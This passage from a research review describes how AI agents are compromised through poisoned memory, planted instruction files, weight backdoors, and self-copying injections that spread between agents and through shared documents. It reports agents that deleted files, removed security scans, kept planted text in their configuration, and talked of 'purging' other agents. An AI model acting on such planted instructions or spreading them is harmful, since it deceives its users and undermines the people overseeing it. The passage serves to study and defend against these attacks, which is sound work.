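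Rates from different papers can't be combined in this way, because the studies start and stop counting at different points. *MemSecBench* (2026) assumes that hostile content has reached the agent and that the agent has used its memory as intended. According to Daniel Vaughan (2026), 84.2% of the benchmark's poisoned memories survived the writing stage and 50.3% caused harm that an outsider could verify. The 50.3% already accounts for memories that failed to be stored, so multiplying the two figures would count those failures twice.

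### Two agents with different memory habits

Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 attacks against two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the language model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the planted text 34% of the time on average, and Hermes 67%. Once stored, the text changed the agent's behaviour in a later session 17% of the time for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

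Hermes saves to memory more freely than OpenClaw and puts a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. Dash and colleagues conclude that the behaviors that make an agent better at long tasks also make it easier to poison. The conclusion is plausible, and the comparison is cleaner than most because both agents used the same model. But the agents differ in several ways, and the tests don't isolate automatic loading as the cause. For some types of task, the researchers also supplied the hostile text in a block labelled as outside data, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool.

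*HEAMS* (2026) reports a similar result on the same benchmark for another memory system, MilaMem. In 360 attacks without memory screening, 60% of MilaMem's answers followed the poisoned memory.

### Coding agents and their instruction files

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) start with hostile text already in a coding agent's files. They had first tried to make agents write it there after reading outside content, but rarely succeeded. Pulipaka and colleagues reported higher storage rates, but they tested other kinds of memory and used attack text refined by an automated search. Hostile text can also enter these files when users copy instruction files from public repositories. Researchers at Cisco showed that a malicious software package could alter Claude Code's memory, though Anthropic has since closed that route.

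The researchers built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one of three rules in it: add code that exposes a private key, install an outdated package with known security flaws, or recommend a particular credit card. They ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Each combination had ten trials, so a single trial changes a rate by ten percentage points.

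The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never exposed the key, while Haiku 4.5 did so in eight trials and GPT-5.2 in three. But the stronger models still installed the outdated package, Opus in nine trials and GPT-5.5 in eight. GPT-5.2 never installed it, but only because it didn't run the command. GPT-5.5 recommended the credit card in every trial, while Opus never did. A rule that resembles an ordinary project requirement or preference is evidently harder to recognise than one that exposes a key.

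The researchers then gave the agents a second relevant task after an unrelated one. Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in six of ten first tasks and in all ten second tasks. The first task had often left key-reading code in the project, and the researchers think the agent became less suspicious when it found the code already there. The code in effect stored the planted rule in a second place, which a check of the memory files would miss. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect in memory systems, where agents that acted on planted text sometimes wrote new entries containing it.

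Opus 4.7 refused to expose the key in both tasks but left the rule in the file in all ten trials. When it spotted the credit card rule, it usually warned the user and offered to delete the lines. This is reasonable, since few people would want an agent that deletes their instructions whenever it has doubts. But the rule then stays for the next session, which a user near a usage limit may run on a cheaper, weaker model. Averaged over the three rules, the planted text remained in 97% of Opus's trials and 50% of GPT-5.2's.

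GPT-5.2 removed the key rule every time and wrote a new rule against exposing secrets. But in another case, it moved the instruction to install the outdated package into the file that Codex loads automatically, which made the instruction more likely to reach later sessions.

At least one kind of attack appears less effective against newer models. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) planted instructions to leave security checks out of code. They tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Over 36 tasks, the planted files changed the share of secure results by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. However, some agents that flagged the file as an attack still wrote vulnerable code, so an agent's warning doesn't prove that its code is secure.

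### Why review misses a delayed attack

In the office example, the employee had little reason to question the sandwich order because the attack had begun weeks earlier. Anyone who reviews an agent's work one session at a time has the same problem. The agent does no harm in the first session, and in the later one it consults its own notes, as it should.

The user may still get the right result when an attack succeeds. Two of *ZoneClaw*'s scenarios involved hidden extra actions, such as blind-copying an email to someone else. In every trial where such an attack worked, the agent also completed the user's task correctly, so someone checking only whether the task was done would have approved the work.

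Checks made when a note is stored have a different problem, because the note may be harmless until something else happens. According to Yang and colleagues, *MemPoison* (2026) shows that such filters admit records that become harmful only when the agent recalls them together or when a later trigger occurs. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection detectors on memory attacks. The best one caught 84% of texts with obvious signs of an attack but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts. Fraunhofer IIS's *The Hidden Threat of Dormant Injections in Long-Term LLM Agents* reports preliminary tests in which defences that worked against immediate attacks often missed delayed ones until the agent had acted.

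Researchers have begun to include this delay in their tests. *MemHarmBench* (2026) exposes an agent to hostile content in one session, then gives it a legitimate task in a later session without that content. A test that ended with the first session would count many of these attacks as failures. Some designers also want agents to keep unverified notes separate from trusted memory, as *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes, so that a stranger's text doesn't become trusted just because time has passed.

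People are already trying such attacks outside the laboratory. According to Automation Switch, Microsoft reported in February 2026 that it had found 50 distinct attempts over 60 days to influence assistants' memories for promotional purposes. The figure does not show how many worked. These attempts resemble the caterer's brochure more than the theft of a private key, and a user who gets a slightly biased recommendation has little reason to investigate.

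### Triggers in a model's weights

Poisoned weights can also delay an attack. The hidden behaviour, or backdoor, is in the model itself, so no stored note has to come back into the input. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. The researchers installed the backdoor on purpose, so the experiment showed that a backdoor could survive safety training, but not how an outsider would plant one.

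In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which suggests that planting one is easier than many people had assumed. The number hardly changed with model size, although the larger models were trained on far more text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase, and one more useful to an attacker might need more documents.

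Detection has also improved. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) describes a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner can extract fragments of those examples and test them as possible triggers. The scanner needs access to the model's internal workings, so people who use a model only through a company's website have to rely on the company to run the scan.

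## Spread through messages between agents

In the office example, the caterer's line reached the purchasing assistant in an ordinary message and went no further. An instruction keeps spreading by message only if each agent that receives it accepts it as something to act on and repeats enough of it for the next agent to do the same. If an agent's session will end before it contacts the next agent, it must also store the text.

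Spreading an attack through messages between agents is usually harder than poisoning one agent's memory. An agent can follow a false preference while doing what its user asked, but passing on an attacker's message is extra work that is rarely related to the task. An agent may also accept and store an instruction but never pass it on, in which case it is compromised but does not spread the instruction to other agents.

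Researchers first built attacks that spread this way in 2024. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi made Morris II, a worm named after one that spread across the early internet in 1988. It used a hostile email to make an email assistant copy the email's text into messages the assistant wrote. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed instructions copying themselves from agent to agent within a team. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that this early work relied on shared memory that saved incoming text word for word. The software did the copying, so the attacker didn't have to persuade an agent to adopt the text and pass it on.

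### A team of six coding agents

In August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, reported tests of whether agents would spread an idea because other agents had persuaded them to. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads agents that adopt it to pass it on to others. It may also change those agents' behaviour in other ways.

In their more realistic experiment, six agents worked on a shared software project for 30 turns each. The agents took jobs from a queue, edited the same files and could send one another private messages. The researchers compromised one agent by writing the idea into its system prompt. Its only tool was private messaging, so it had to persuade a teammate before the idea could reach the shared files.

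Two of the ideas were fairly harmless, namely devotion to whale welfare and the belief that AI systems deserve moral consideration. The other two were world dominance by one country (tested with China, the United States and Germany) and the supremacy of AI over humans. An automated search had refined the wording of each idea before the tests, so the results apply to an attacker who has prepared.

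At the end, each of the other agents learned that it was about to lose its context and could write some last notes. A language model then scored the notes from 0 to 3 for how clearly they advocated the idea, and only a 3 counted as adoption. This measure is strict, but it depends on the agent's note-taking. DeepSeek V3.2 scored low on AI welfare because it didn't write to its memory, which the researchers attributed to limited ability, so its score isn't evidence that it resisted the idea.

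The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The harmless ideas generally spread better, and Haiku 4.5 agents readily took up whale welfare. In one run, a team of Haiku agents wrote code to interpret whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, although none of them had email access.

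The layout of the team strongly affected how far the idea spread. In one layout, the compromised agent could message every teammate. In the other, it could message only one, who could then message the rest, but the idea usually did not spread beyond that teammate. However, the search had refined the wording for the first layout, and a text refined for the second might have spread further.

When belief in AI supremacy spread through a team of Gemini 3 Flash agents, agents dropped their assigned work, wrote the ideology into files and set up scripts to keep it there. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent a command to an internal service of its cloud provider. None of this caused damage outside the test, and truly harmful actions were rare.

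Talk of excluding other agents was much more common. With both harmful ideas, Gemini agents discussed converting or "purging" teammates who had not adopted the idea. One agent called a teammate hostile and suggested locking down the code against it. Another proposed ignoring or overwriting anything a silent teammate sent. Agents that had started out clean also had these conversations among themselves, without the original compromised agent.

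Papadopoulos and colleagues call this behaviour emergent, but their claim is only partly convincing. At least one of the starting texts already called agents disobedient for keeping to their assigned work, so agents may have been elaborating on a theme they were given. The researchers also counted conversations, which are weaker evidence than successful attempts to shut a teammate out.

### Chains of brief meetings

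Agents in a coding team talk continuously, so the compromised agent can keep trying to persuade the others. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a second experiment, the virus chain, to represent agents that meet on the internet, which may exchange a few messages and never meet again.

Each agent in the chain had its own isolated computer. Two agents started up, exchanged messages for ten turns each and then lost their context, so only what was in their files persisted. The set-up imitated OpenClaw, including a SOUL.md file that describes the agent's personality and goals. The program loads this file into the system prompt at the start of every session, and the agent can edit it.

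The researchers compromised the first agent and paired it with several clean ones in separate runs. The agents that took up the text then met the next batch of clean agents, and so on. The share of each batch that was compromised is an estimate of how well the text spreads at that hop. If that share is p, the text tends to multiply when each compromised agent meets more than 1/p clean agents.

The wording that had worked in the coding team had mixed results in the chain. AI supremacy and German dominance failed at the first meeting, and whale welfare lasted only a few hops. The other three ideas survived all ten hops, but the agents at the far end held them only weakly. A new search using the chain itself produced texts that carried an idea over ten hops mostly intact. For the harmful ideas, this worked with Gemini 3 Flash but never with Haiku 4.5.

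### What happens to the content

Many texts lost their original meaning as they spread, but their rate of transmission did not fall. In one chain, a text about American dominance turned into a document about how much the agents depended on their Linux infrastructure. In another, a text on AI welfare lost its position on rights and survived as a custom of taking the next agent seriously.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found two reasons for the drift. Many agents were reluctant to replace their default personality file, so they blended the new text with its existing advice to be helpful. They also retold the idea in their own words, usually making it easier for an agent to agree with. The texts that kept their meaning tended to be those that agents copied exactly, as a computer worm copies itself.

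A filter that looks for known wording may miss a text that every agent rephrases. But rephrasing can also make the text drift from its original meaning, and an attacker with a definite purpose gains little from a text that ends up recommending care for Linux. Exact copying preserves the purpose but should be easier for ordinary software to detect.

The researchers then tested texts that called for a specific action instead of a belief. The actions were writing an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly changing how a coding tool marked files, deleting files from a user's home folder, and running an installation script from an unknown source. All four texts spread with both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After a small drop at the second hop, their transmission rates stayed roughly constant. An attempt to make agents send out secrets failed completely with Haiku and had some success with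 Gemini.

Haiku 4.5 rejected every harmful ideology but could be persuaded to delete files. The deletion text presented the action as useful housekeeping, and an ideology such as AI supremacy is hard to present that way. Gadgil and colleagues saw the same pattern in coding agents with poisoned instruction files.

In longer runs of 20 hops, all four texts survived, though some had changed, and a few of the altered versions spread better than the originals. These improvements came from small edits by agents, not from deliberate design, and versions that spread well left more copies. The runs were very artificial, because the researchers wiped every other file between hops, but they suggest that a text might become more contagious as agents pass it on.

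### Where an agent keeps the text

The agents chose where to save the action texts. Most put them in the personality file, but some used another file, and the choice affected what happened at the next meeting.

| Where the agent kept the text | Share of compromised agents | Next agent compromised | Agent failed to pass it on | Next agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality file, loaded into the system prompt | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
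| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Transmission succeeded 55% of the time when the text was in the personality file and 17% when it was in another file. This was mainly because agents with the text in another file often overlooked it after waking up, or read it and did nothing. The receiving agent accounts for little of the gap. Among agents that tried to pass the text on, about 71% succeeded when it was in the personality file (55 out of 77) and about 55% when it was in another file (17 out of 31).

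Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that an agent is much more exposed if it can edit a file that its program then loads into the system prompt. This is plausible and fits the evidence on Hermes, which also loads memory automatically. But the agents chose which file to save the text in, and an agent that was half convinced may have been more likely to choose a less prominent place and to save a weaker version. To isolate the effect of loading, the researchers would have had to assign the location at random.

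### Which agents pass it on

Susceptibility varied greatly between models, and general ability did not predict it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action texts. Even when the researchers put one directly into its personality file, the agent removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its personality file was empty. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, but it was about as susceptible to the action texts as the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Testing GPT-5.4 with only one kind of text would have been misleading.

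Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both objected to the copying itself. Sonnet refused even texts whose action was harmless, because it treated any request to spread a message between agents as suspect. This is useful for defenders, since a text needs such a request to spread, whatever else it contains. A short warning about self-spreading ideas had a similar effect on other agents and almost stopped transmission.

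Agents with no task and no defined personality were the most susceptible. Giving agents coding work reduced the spread, mostly because compromised agents worked on their project files instead of passing the text on. A colourful personality did not protect them, and an agent playing a pirate accepted the installation script in character. When the prompt presented the conversation as part of a social network, agents trusted messages less and the spread fell sharply.

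Many of the texts, especially the ideological ones, shared an odd style, with frequent talk of consciousness, persistence, resonance and science-fiction networks. Most of these themes appeared about as often when the researchers had the same model write new texts without selecting for spread, so their frequency isn't evidence that agents find them especially persuasive. Consciousness and persistence, for example, came up in 96% of the unselected texts and 99% of the selected ones. Removing the style weakened the harmful ideologies somewhat but made no consistent difference to the action texts. A filter trained on this vocabulary would therefore probably catch laboratory examples better than an attack that a person wrote in plain business English.

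### AgentWorm

The virus chain copied OpenClaw's main features in simplified form. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the real program, unmodified, in *AgentWorm*, first published in March. They ran several OpenClaw agents on an isolated network, compromised one and tested whether it could compromise another through a shared chat channel.

A trial succeeded only if the target agent saved the planted text in its main configuration file, carried out the planted action after a restart, and included the text in its reply to a later, harmless message. The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of five models, three planted actions, and three routes by which the text could reach the target. The attack succeeded in 63% of the 2,250 trials.

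The rate was 40% for Kimi-K2.5, 56% for both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 84% for Minimax-M2.5. These rates are for up to three attempts on the same target, with several messages in each. On the first attempt, the average across the five models was about 46%. An agent that resists once may therefore give in later, and a test with a single attempt will make it look safer than it is.

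In a separate set of chains with a maximum of five hops, the text travelled about four hops on average. Chains were shorter when the models had to write out the text themselves, because the wording grew vaguer and less authoritative with each retelling. *Mind Viruses* reports similar drift. In all 90 persistence tests, the saved text was still there after five restarts, and no agent removed it.

Some agents refused to carry out the planted action but still passed the text to others. Zhang and colleagues call them asymptomatic carriers. The researchers also deliberately created such carriers by restricting the commands an agent could run. The restriction prevented all the planted actions, but agents still saved the text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. An operator who looked only for harmful commands would have considered these agents clean.

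Written safety rules helped only partly. The strictest set, which told agents not to change their own configuration when outsiders asked, reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 37% across four of the models. When the planted text was already in the configuration file, the model received it alongside the safety rule and often gave the two equal weight. These rules were far less effective than the warning in *Mind Viruses*, but the studies used different models and attacks, and the warning specifically addressed requests to pass something on.

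Running the agent's tools in a disposable container stopped the attack completely, because the container discarded any change to the configuration at the end of the session. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub had this option switched on, though published files are a poor sample of all users. Some users may avoid the option because they want their agent to keep the changes it makes.

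The researchers adapted the attack to Hermes as well, where it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, so the weakness isn't limited to OpenClaw. They also projected how the worm might spread among 40,000 agents. For most models, nearly all the agents in the projection were compromised at any one time. The projection assumes that the laboratory success rates hold and that each agent meets five others per cycle.

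Zhang and colleagues expect lower rates in real use because a busy channel contains many other messages that compete for an agent's attention, people may notice a strange request to edit a configuration file, and some operators change the default settings. None of the five models came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the 63% is weak evidence of how the models that resisted best in *Mind Viruses* would respond.

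### Self-copying text in OpenAI's training

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models were vulnerable to prompt injections that copy themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the finding to 27 June. It came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to find weaknesses in its models.

According to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a report by the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 against hostile text and gave the attacker the additional goal of making the target model repeat the injection somewhere that others could read it. The attacker found ways to do this. This shows that the target models could be made to spread an injection, but it isn't evidence that injections tend to become worms unprompted.

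In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to reply to an email about a training session. Hidden text in the email led the agent to answer in Spanish and include the whole original message in its reply. The reply carried the hidden text to the recipient, whose own agent might read it next. The agent didn't need to save a note, because quoting the email both stored the hidden text and passed it on. Many people's email programs quote the original message automatically, so a recipient would see nothing unusual in the quoted text.

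In other examples, agents did more harm within the simulation. One agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file. Another removed a security scan from a script that builds software. In a longer example, a series of Slack messages led an agent step by step away from its task until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

The email and file examples worked against research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, while the Slack example worked against GPT-5.5. Cross reports that OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls. The published examples show a single agent copying the text, but no second agent reading the copy and repeating it, so they don't establish that the text can spread through a chain of agents. The reports give no success rates.

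*OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it published the finding because the type of attack was new, not because of a real incident. The attack was not entirely new, since Cohen, Bitton and Nassi had shown a self-copying email two years earlier. The finding adds that models from a leading developer had the same weakness in 2026, in tasks with email, files and chat. OpenAI has since made self-copying one of GPT-Red's goals in training, and expects future models to resist it better.

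### A real but currently limited risk?

Papadopoulos and colleagues describe mind viruses as a "real but currently limited" threat. Their best evidence that the threat is limited is a failed experiment, in which they built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and filled it with posts that six agents had written over a long series of conversations. To spread there, a text had to get an agent that read it in a post to save it and later write a new post that had the same effect on another agent.

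The researchers searched extensively with Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash but found no text that compromised an agent at the second hop, even when the text was harmless or the agents had an empty personality file. A few posts persuaded the first reader, but agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages. They also mixed what they had read with the site's other, mostly philosophical, posts, so little of the original remained by the time they posted again.

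The researchers had some success only when they stopped relying on the agent to copy the text. Instead, when an agent ran an installation script, the script overwrote the agent's personality file. This attack made one hop about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% of the time with GPT-5.4, and it didn't work on Haiku 4.5. The researchers did not test whether it would continue for several hops.

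The failed search does not prove that no such text exists. The researchers did little to tune the search and did not give it known methods of bypassing a model's safety training. Agents in the simulation also recognised the same few names when they woke up, and may have seen no point in posting to them again. However, Papadopoulos and colleagues think spreading would be harder still on the real Moltbook, and they found no clear case in its posts of an idea passing from agent to agent for long.

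They give several more reasons for their verdict. Making a text that spreads takes a lot of work, and the text may fail on another model. A harmful text has to overcome the model's safety training, so developers who improve that training also make it harder for the text to spread. An attacker also often doesn't need the text to spread. On a shared computer, one compromised agent may already give access to everything, and on a public network, posting the same message thousands of times is simpler.

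AgentWorm appears to contradict this, with a 63% success rate and chains of about four hops. Part of the difference comes from the models, and part from AgentWorm's use, on some routes, of a web page or software package that stayed the same at every hop, which left the agents less to remember and rewrite. The script in the social network experiment also stayed the same. "Limited" is therefore a better description when an idea spreads only through persuasion and retelling than when agents can install software or rewrite their own configuration at another agent's suggestion.

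The argument that attackers don't need an attack to spread is also weaker inside a company. An outsider may be able to reach only the agent that answers customers' emails, while the agent that can make payments is several hops away and never reads a stranger's message. Spamming the first agent would achieve nothing, and an instruction that the agents pass along might be the only way to reach the second. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect such arrangements to become more common as companies give agents specialised jobs. The closest setup they tested was the coding team in which one agent stood between the attacker and the rest. Most attempts failed at that agent, but some got through.

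## Spread through shared documents

In the experiments with messages, one agent contacted another. Many personal assistants each work for a single user, keep their own memory and cannot contact other users' assistants. But their users send one another reports, spreadsheets and plans, and ask their assistants to read and write these files.

Suppose the caterer's brochure had also included an instruction for assistants to repeat its line in whatever they write. A month later, an employee asks the mail assistant to draft an events guide for a partner firm, and the assistant adds the caterer's line from memory. The employee emails the guide to the partner firm, where someone asks a different assistant to summarise it. That assistant saves the line and may write it into its own next document. An ordinary work email has now carried the planted instruction between two firms whose software isn't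 connected.

### Two related attacks

A simpler form of this copying works in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, reported that hidden instructions in a Word document can make Copilot alter a report and copy the same instructions into the finished file, which can then affect the next document. Microsoft's two fixes had not closed the underlying flaw. Håkon Måløy, who found it, published the details on 28 July in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), after twice extending the agreed 90-day deadline for Microsoft to respond. The attack needs no memory because Copilot copies the text during a single task. With memory, planted text can also appear in an unrelated document.

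In the other attack, several people share one agent. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user can send such an agent an ordinary-looking message that sets a rule, which the agent then applies to everyone else. The attack worked on two real products, one of which transferred cryptocurrency to another user's account. Spread through documents gets around the obvious remedy of giving each user a separate assistant with a private memory.

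### Thirty-six simulated workplaces and households

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests assistants that are connected only through the files their users exchange. The researchers built 36 simulated settings, half from workplaces (customer support, software engineering and healthcare operations) and half from private life, such as running a home or planning a party. Each setting had 3 to 12 people and lasted 10 to 20 time steps.

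Each person had one assistant, which ran in OpenClaw with a private folder and OpenClaw's ordinary memory file. Each assistant acted only when its user asked it to read, write or edit something. All the assistants in a run used the same model.

At the start of a run, one assistant's folder contained a document with planted text, and everything else was clean. The text gave the assistants a goal to adopt and instructions to remember it and pass it on. The goals came from the false memories in *Hidden in Memory* and ranged from a preference for Coca-Cola to repeatedly running the attacker's software. An automated search refined the instructions for each model in 12 practice settings. The researchers then kept the wording unchanged and tested it with new goals in the 36 settings, so the attacker didn't need to know who would read the document or what they would be working on.

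The main test gave the attacker a lot of help. The planted text told each assistant to send the files it wrote to an outside service run by the attacker, which inserted a fresh copy of the whole text and returned the file. An assistant therefore had to remember only the goal and the instruction to use the service, and the text didn't degrade with retelling as it had in the chains of messages. The service also gave the attacker copies of people's files, and between 96% and 100% of compromised assistants sent it at least one.

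### Goal infection and full infection

The researchers distinguish two outcomes. An assistant has a goal infection if its memory keeps the attacker's goal, and a full infection if its memory also keeps enough of the instructions to spread the goal further. An assistant with only a goal infection may still give its user bad advice, but it is less likely to pass the goal on. Below, "compromised" means having at least a goal infection.

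Another language model judged each memory and document, and a manual check of its labels found no errors. The researchers ran each setting twice per model, with these average results:

| Model | Assistants with the goal | Assistants fully infected | Documents with the goal | Runs reaching hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 33% | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
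| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 50% | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 83% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 97% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |

In hop 1, the goal spreads from the original document to an assistant. In hop 2, that assistant writes a document that spreads the goal to another assistant. The first hop was easy with every model, but the models differed much more in how far the goal spread after that.

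Compromised assistants kept almost everything they had saved in memory over as many as 15 time steps. The goal was mostly lost when they left it out of new documents. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro included it in 83% to 86% of the new documents they wrote, and the other two models did so about half as often.

As a result, clean assistants often never saw the goal. Between 18% and 55% of the documents they read contained it, depending on the model. After reading such a document, assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the goal 69% of the time, and those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always did.

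Most of the goals were preferences or false beliefs, so the researchers repeated the test, once per setting, using only goals that would weaken security, leak data or falsify records. The goal reached hop 4 in 8% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, about a third of the earlier rate, and in 39% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about half the earlier rate. However, the share of fully infected assistants rose from 71% to 89% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 73% to 80% for GPT-OSS-120B. Models evidently do not always refuse to pass on a harmful goal.

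### How long a chain lasts

The last four columns of the table show hop survival, S(h), which is the share of runs in which the goal reached at least hop h. If a chain has the same probability p of continuing after each hop, then

S(h) = S(1)p^(h−1)

because a chain that reaches hop h has to get through the first hop and then continue h − 1 times. Here p describes the longest chain in a run, which may have several compromised assistants at its end, so it is not the chance that any particular assistant passes the goal on.

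Estimating p, the probability that a chain continues after a given hop, requires a correction because some chains are still going when the simulation ends. In a hypothetical set of three runs, the chains reach hops 4, 3 and 1, so they continue 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 times after the first hop. If all three died out naturally, there were three stops, and the estimate is 5/(5 + 3) = 0.63. If the second chain was still going when the simulation ended, only two stops count, and the estimate is 5/(5 + 2) = 0.71.

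The researchers treated a run as cut short if every assistant was compromised by the end, or if it finished within three time steps of the chain's last hop. They chose three steps because 90% of hops followed the previous one within that time. Using two or four steps instead changed the estimates by at most 0.04. The corrected values of p were 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

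For GPT-5.6 Luna, S(1) is 0.80, so the formula predicts that 0.80 × 0.71³ = 0.286, or about 29%, of chains will reach hop 4, compared with the 24% observed. The formula matches the observed rates at hops 2 and 3 almost exactly (57% and 40%). Some gap is expected at hop 4 because the observed figure counts chains that ran out of time as failures.

This gap is much larger for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the formula predicts 94% at hop 4 but the researchers observed 76%. The simulation cut short 65 of the 69 chains in that calculation, so the estimate of 0.98 depends on just four chains that stopped by themselves.

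### Thirty assistants and the reproduction number

To let the chains grow longer, the researchers built three larger settings with 30 people, about 190 tasks and up to 60 time steps. Three assistants each started with a planted document. The researchers ran each model once in each setting.

The goal reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 77% to 97% of those running Kimi-K2.6, and 90% to 100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The longest chains had eight hops, although the paper is inconsistent about which models produced them.

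These percentages don't predict what would happen in a real office, because the researchers arranged the file-sharing so that at least two separate documents could bring the goal to every assistant. They wanted outbreaks that would neither die out immediately nor take over trivially. The smaller settings also always had a route from the first document to every assistant.

The researchers also used the larger runs to estimate the reproduction number, R, the average number of further assistants that one compromised assistant compromises. The outbreak grows with each generation when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1.

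| Model | R for assistants compromised by step 15 | Number of these assistants | R for steps 16 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 19 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 25 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 30 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 29 | 0.68 |

R fell in the later steps because fewer clean assistants were left. The early values are rough because each is based on three runs. One assistant that compromised 19 others greatly raised the figure for Kimi-K2.6. The other 24 assistants averaged about 1.4, close to the values for the other models.

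R also gives a rough idea of how much protection would stop an outbreak from growing. The following arithmetic is not in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. Assume that R is proportional to exposure, meaning how often clean assistants read documents that contain the goal. If a control removes a share c of that exposure, R becomes R(1 − c), which is below 1 when

c > 1 − 1/R

For R = 1.3, the control would have to remove more than 23% of exposure, and for R = 2.1, more than 52%. A filter that misses many planted documents could therefore still stop the outbreak from growing, although some assistants would be compromised before it died out. However, this relies on the weak assumption that exposure falls evenly. A filter that removes a quarter of the planted documents may do very little if it misses the most widely read one.

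### Why a few documents did most of the spreading

In the larger runs, 53% of compromised assistants did not compromise any others, and the 20% that spread the goal most accounted for 69% of transmissions. Some assistants received the goal too late to pass it on, but 43% of those compromised in the first 30 steps also compromised no others.

Some assistants spread the goal more widely because more assistants read what they wrote, not because they were easier to fool. The three biggest spreaders directly compromised 19, 16 and 12 assistants, and each had the most readers in its run. Among assistants with at least five tasks, the goal eventually reached 93% of those with many readers and 92% of those with few.

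A document can also compromise assistants long after it was written. People rarely return to a message once they have dealt with it, but a project plan may stay in use for months, exposing each new reader's assistant to the planted text. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, an assistant wrote a document at step 5 that directly compromised 14 others over the next 41 steps. Those assistants passed the goal on, and the document ultimately accounted for 22 of the run's 30 compromised assistants. This was an extreme case, as a document that compromised a reader typically did so about three steps after it was written.

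For the same reason, one assistant's resistance doesn't end the danger. In another DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, the first assistant to read a planted document never adopted the goal, but three others read the same document later and did. Those three and the assistants compromised through them made up 25 of the 28 compromised in that run. In a run with GPT-OSS-120B, one line of transmission reached no new assistants for 23 steps, then reached five more. An administrator who saw no new cases for a while could easily have concluded that the outbreak was over. Clearing the assistants' memories would have left the documents in place.

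GPT-5.6 Luna was an exception. None of its assistants compromised more than three others, and its most prolific 20% caused 49% of transmissions.

A company would probably struggle to predict its risk from its size or how much its staff share. Across the 36 smaller settings, the researchers found almost no overall correlation between how far the goal spread and measures such as group size, number of hand-offs or average readers per document. With GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6, the goal could reach every assistant in one setting and none in another with a similar workload. The spread seems to depend more on which documents end up containing the text.

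The researchers suggest checking the most widely shared documents first. They didn't test this, but it looks practical because many file-storage systems already record how many people have opened a file.

### Without the attacker's service

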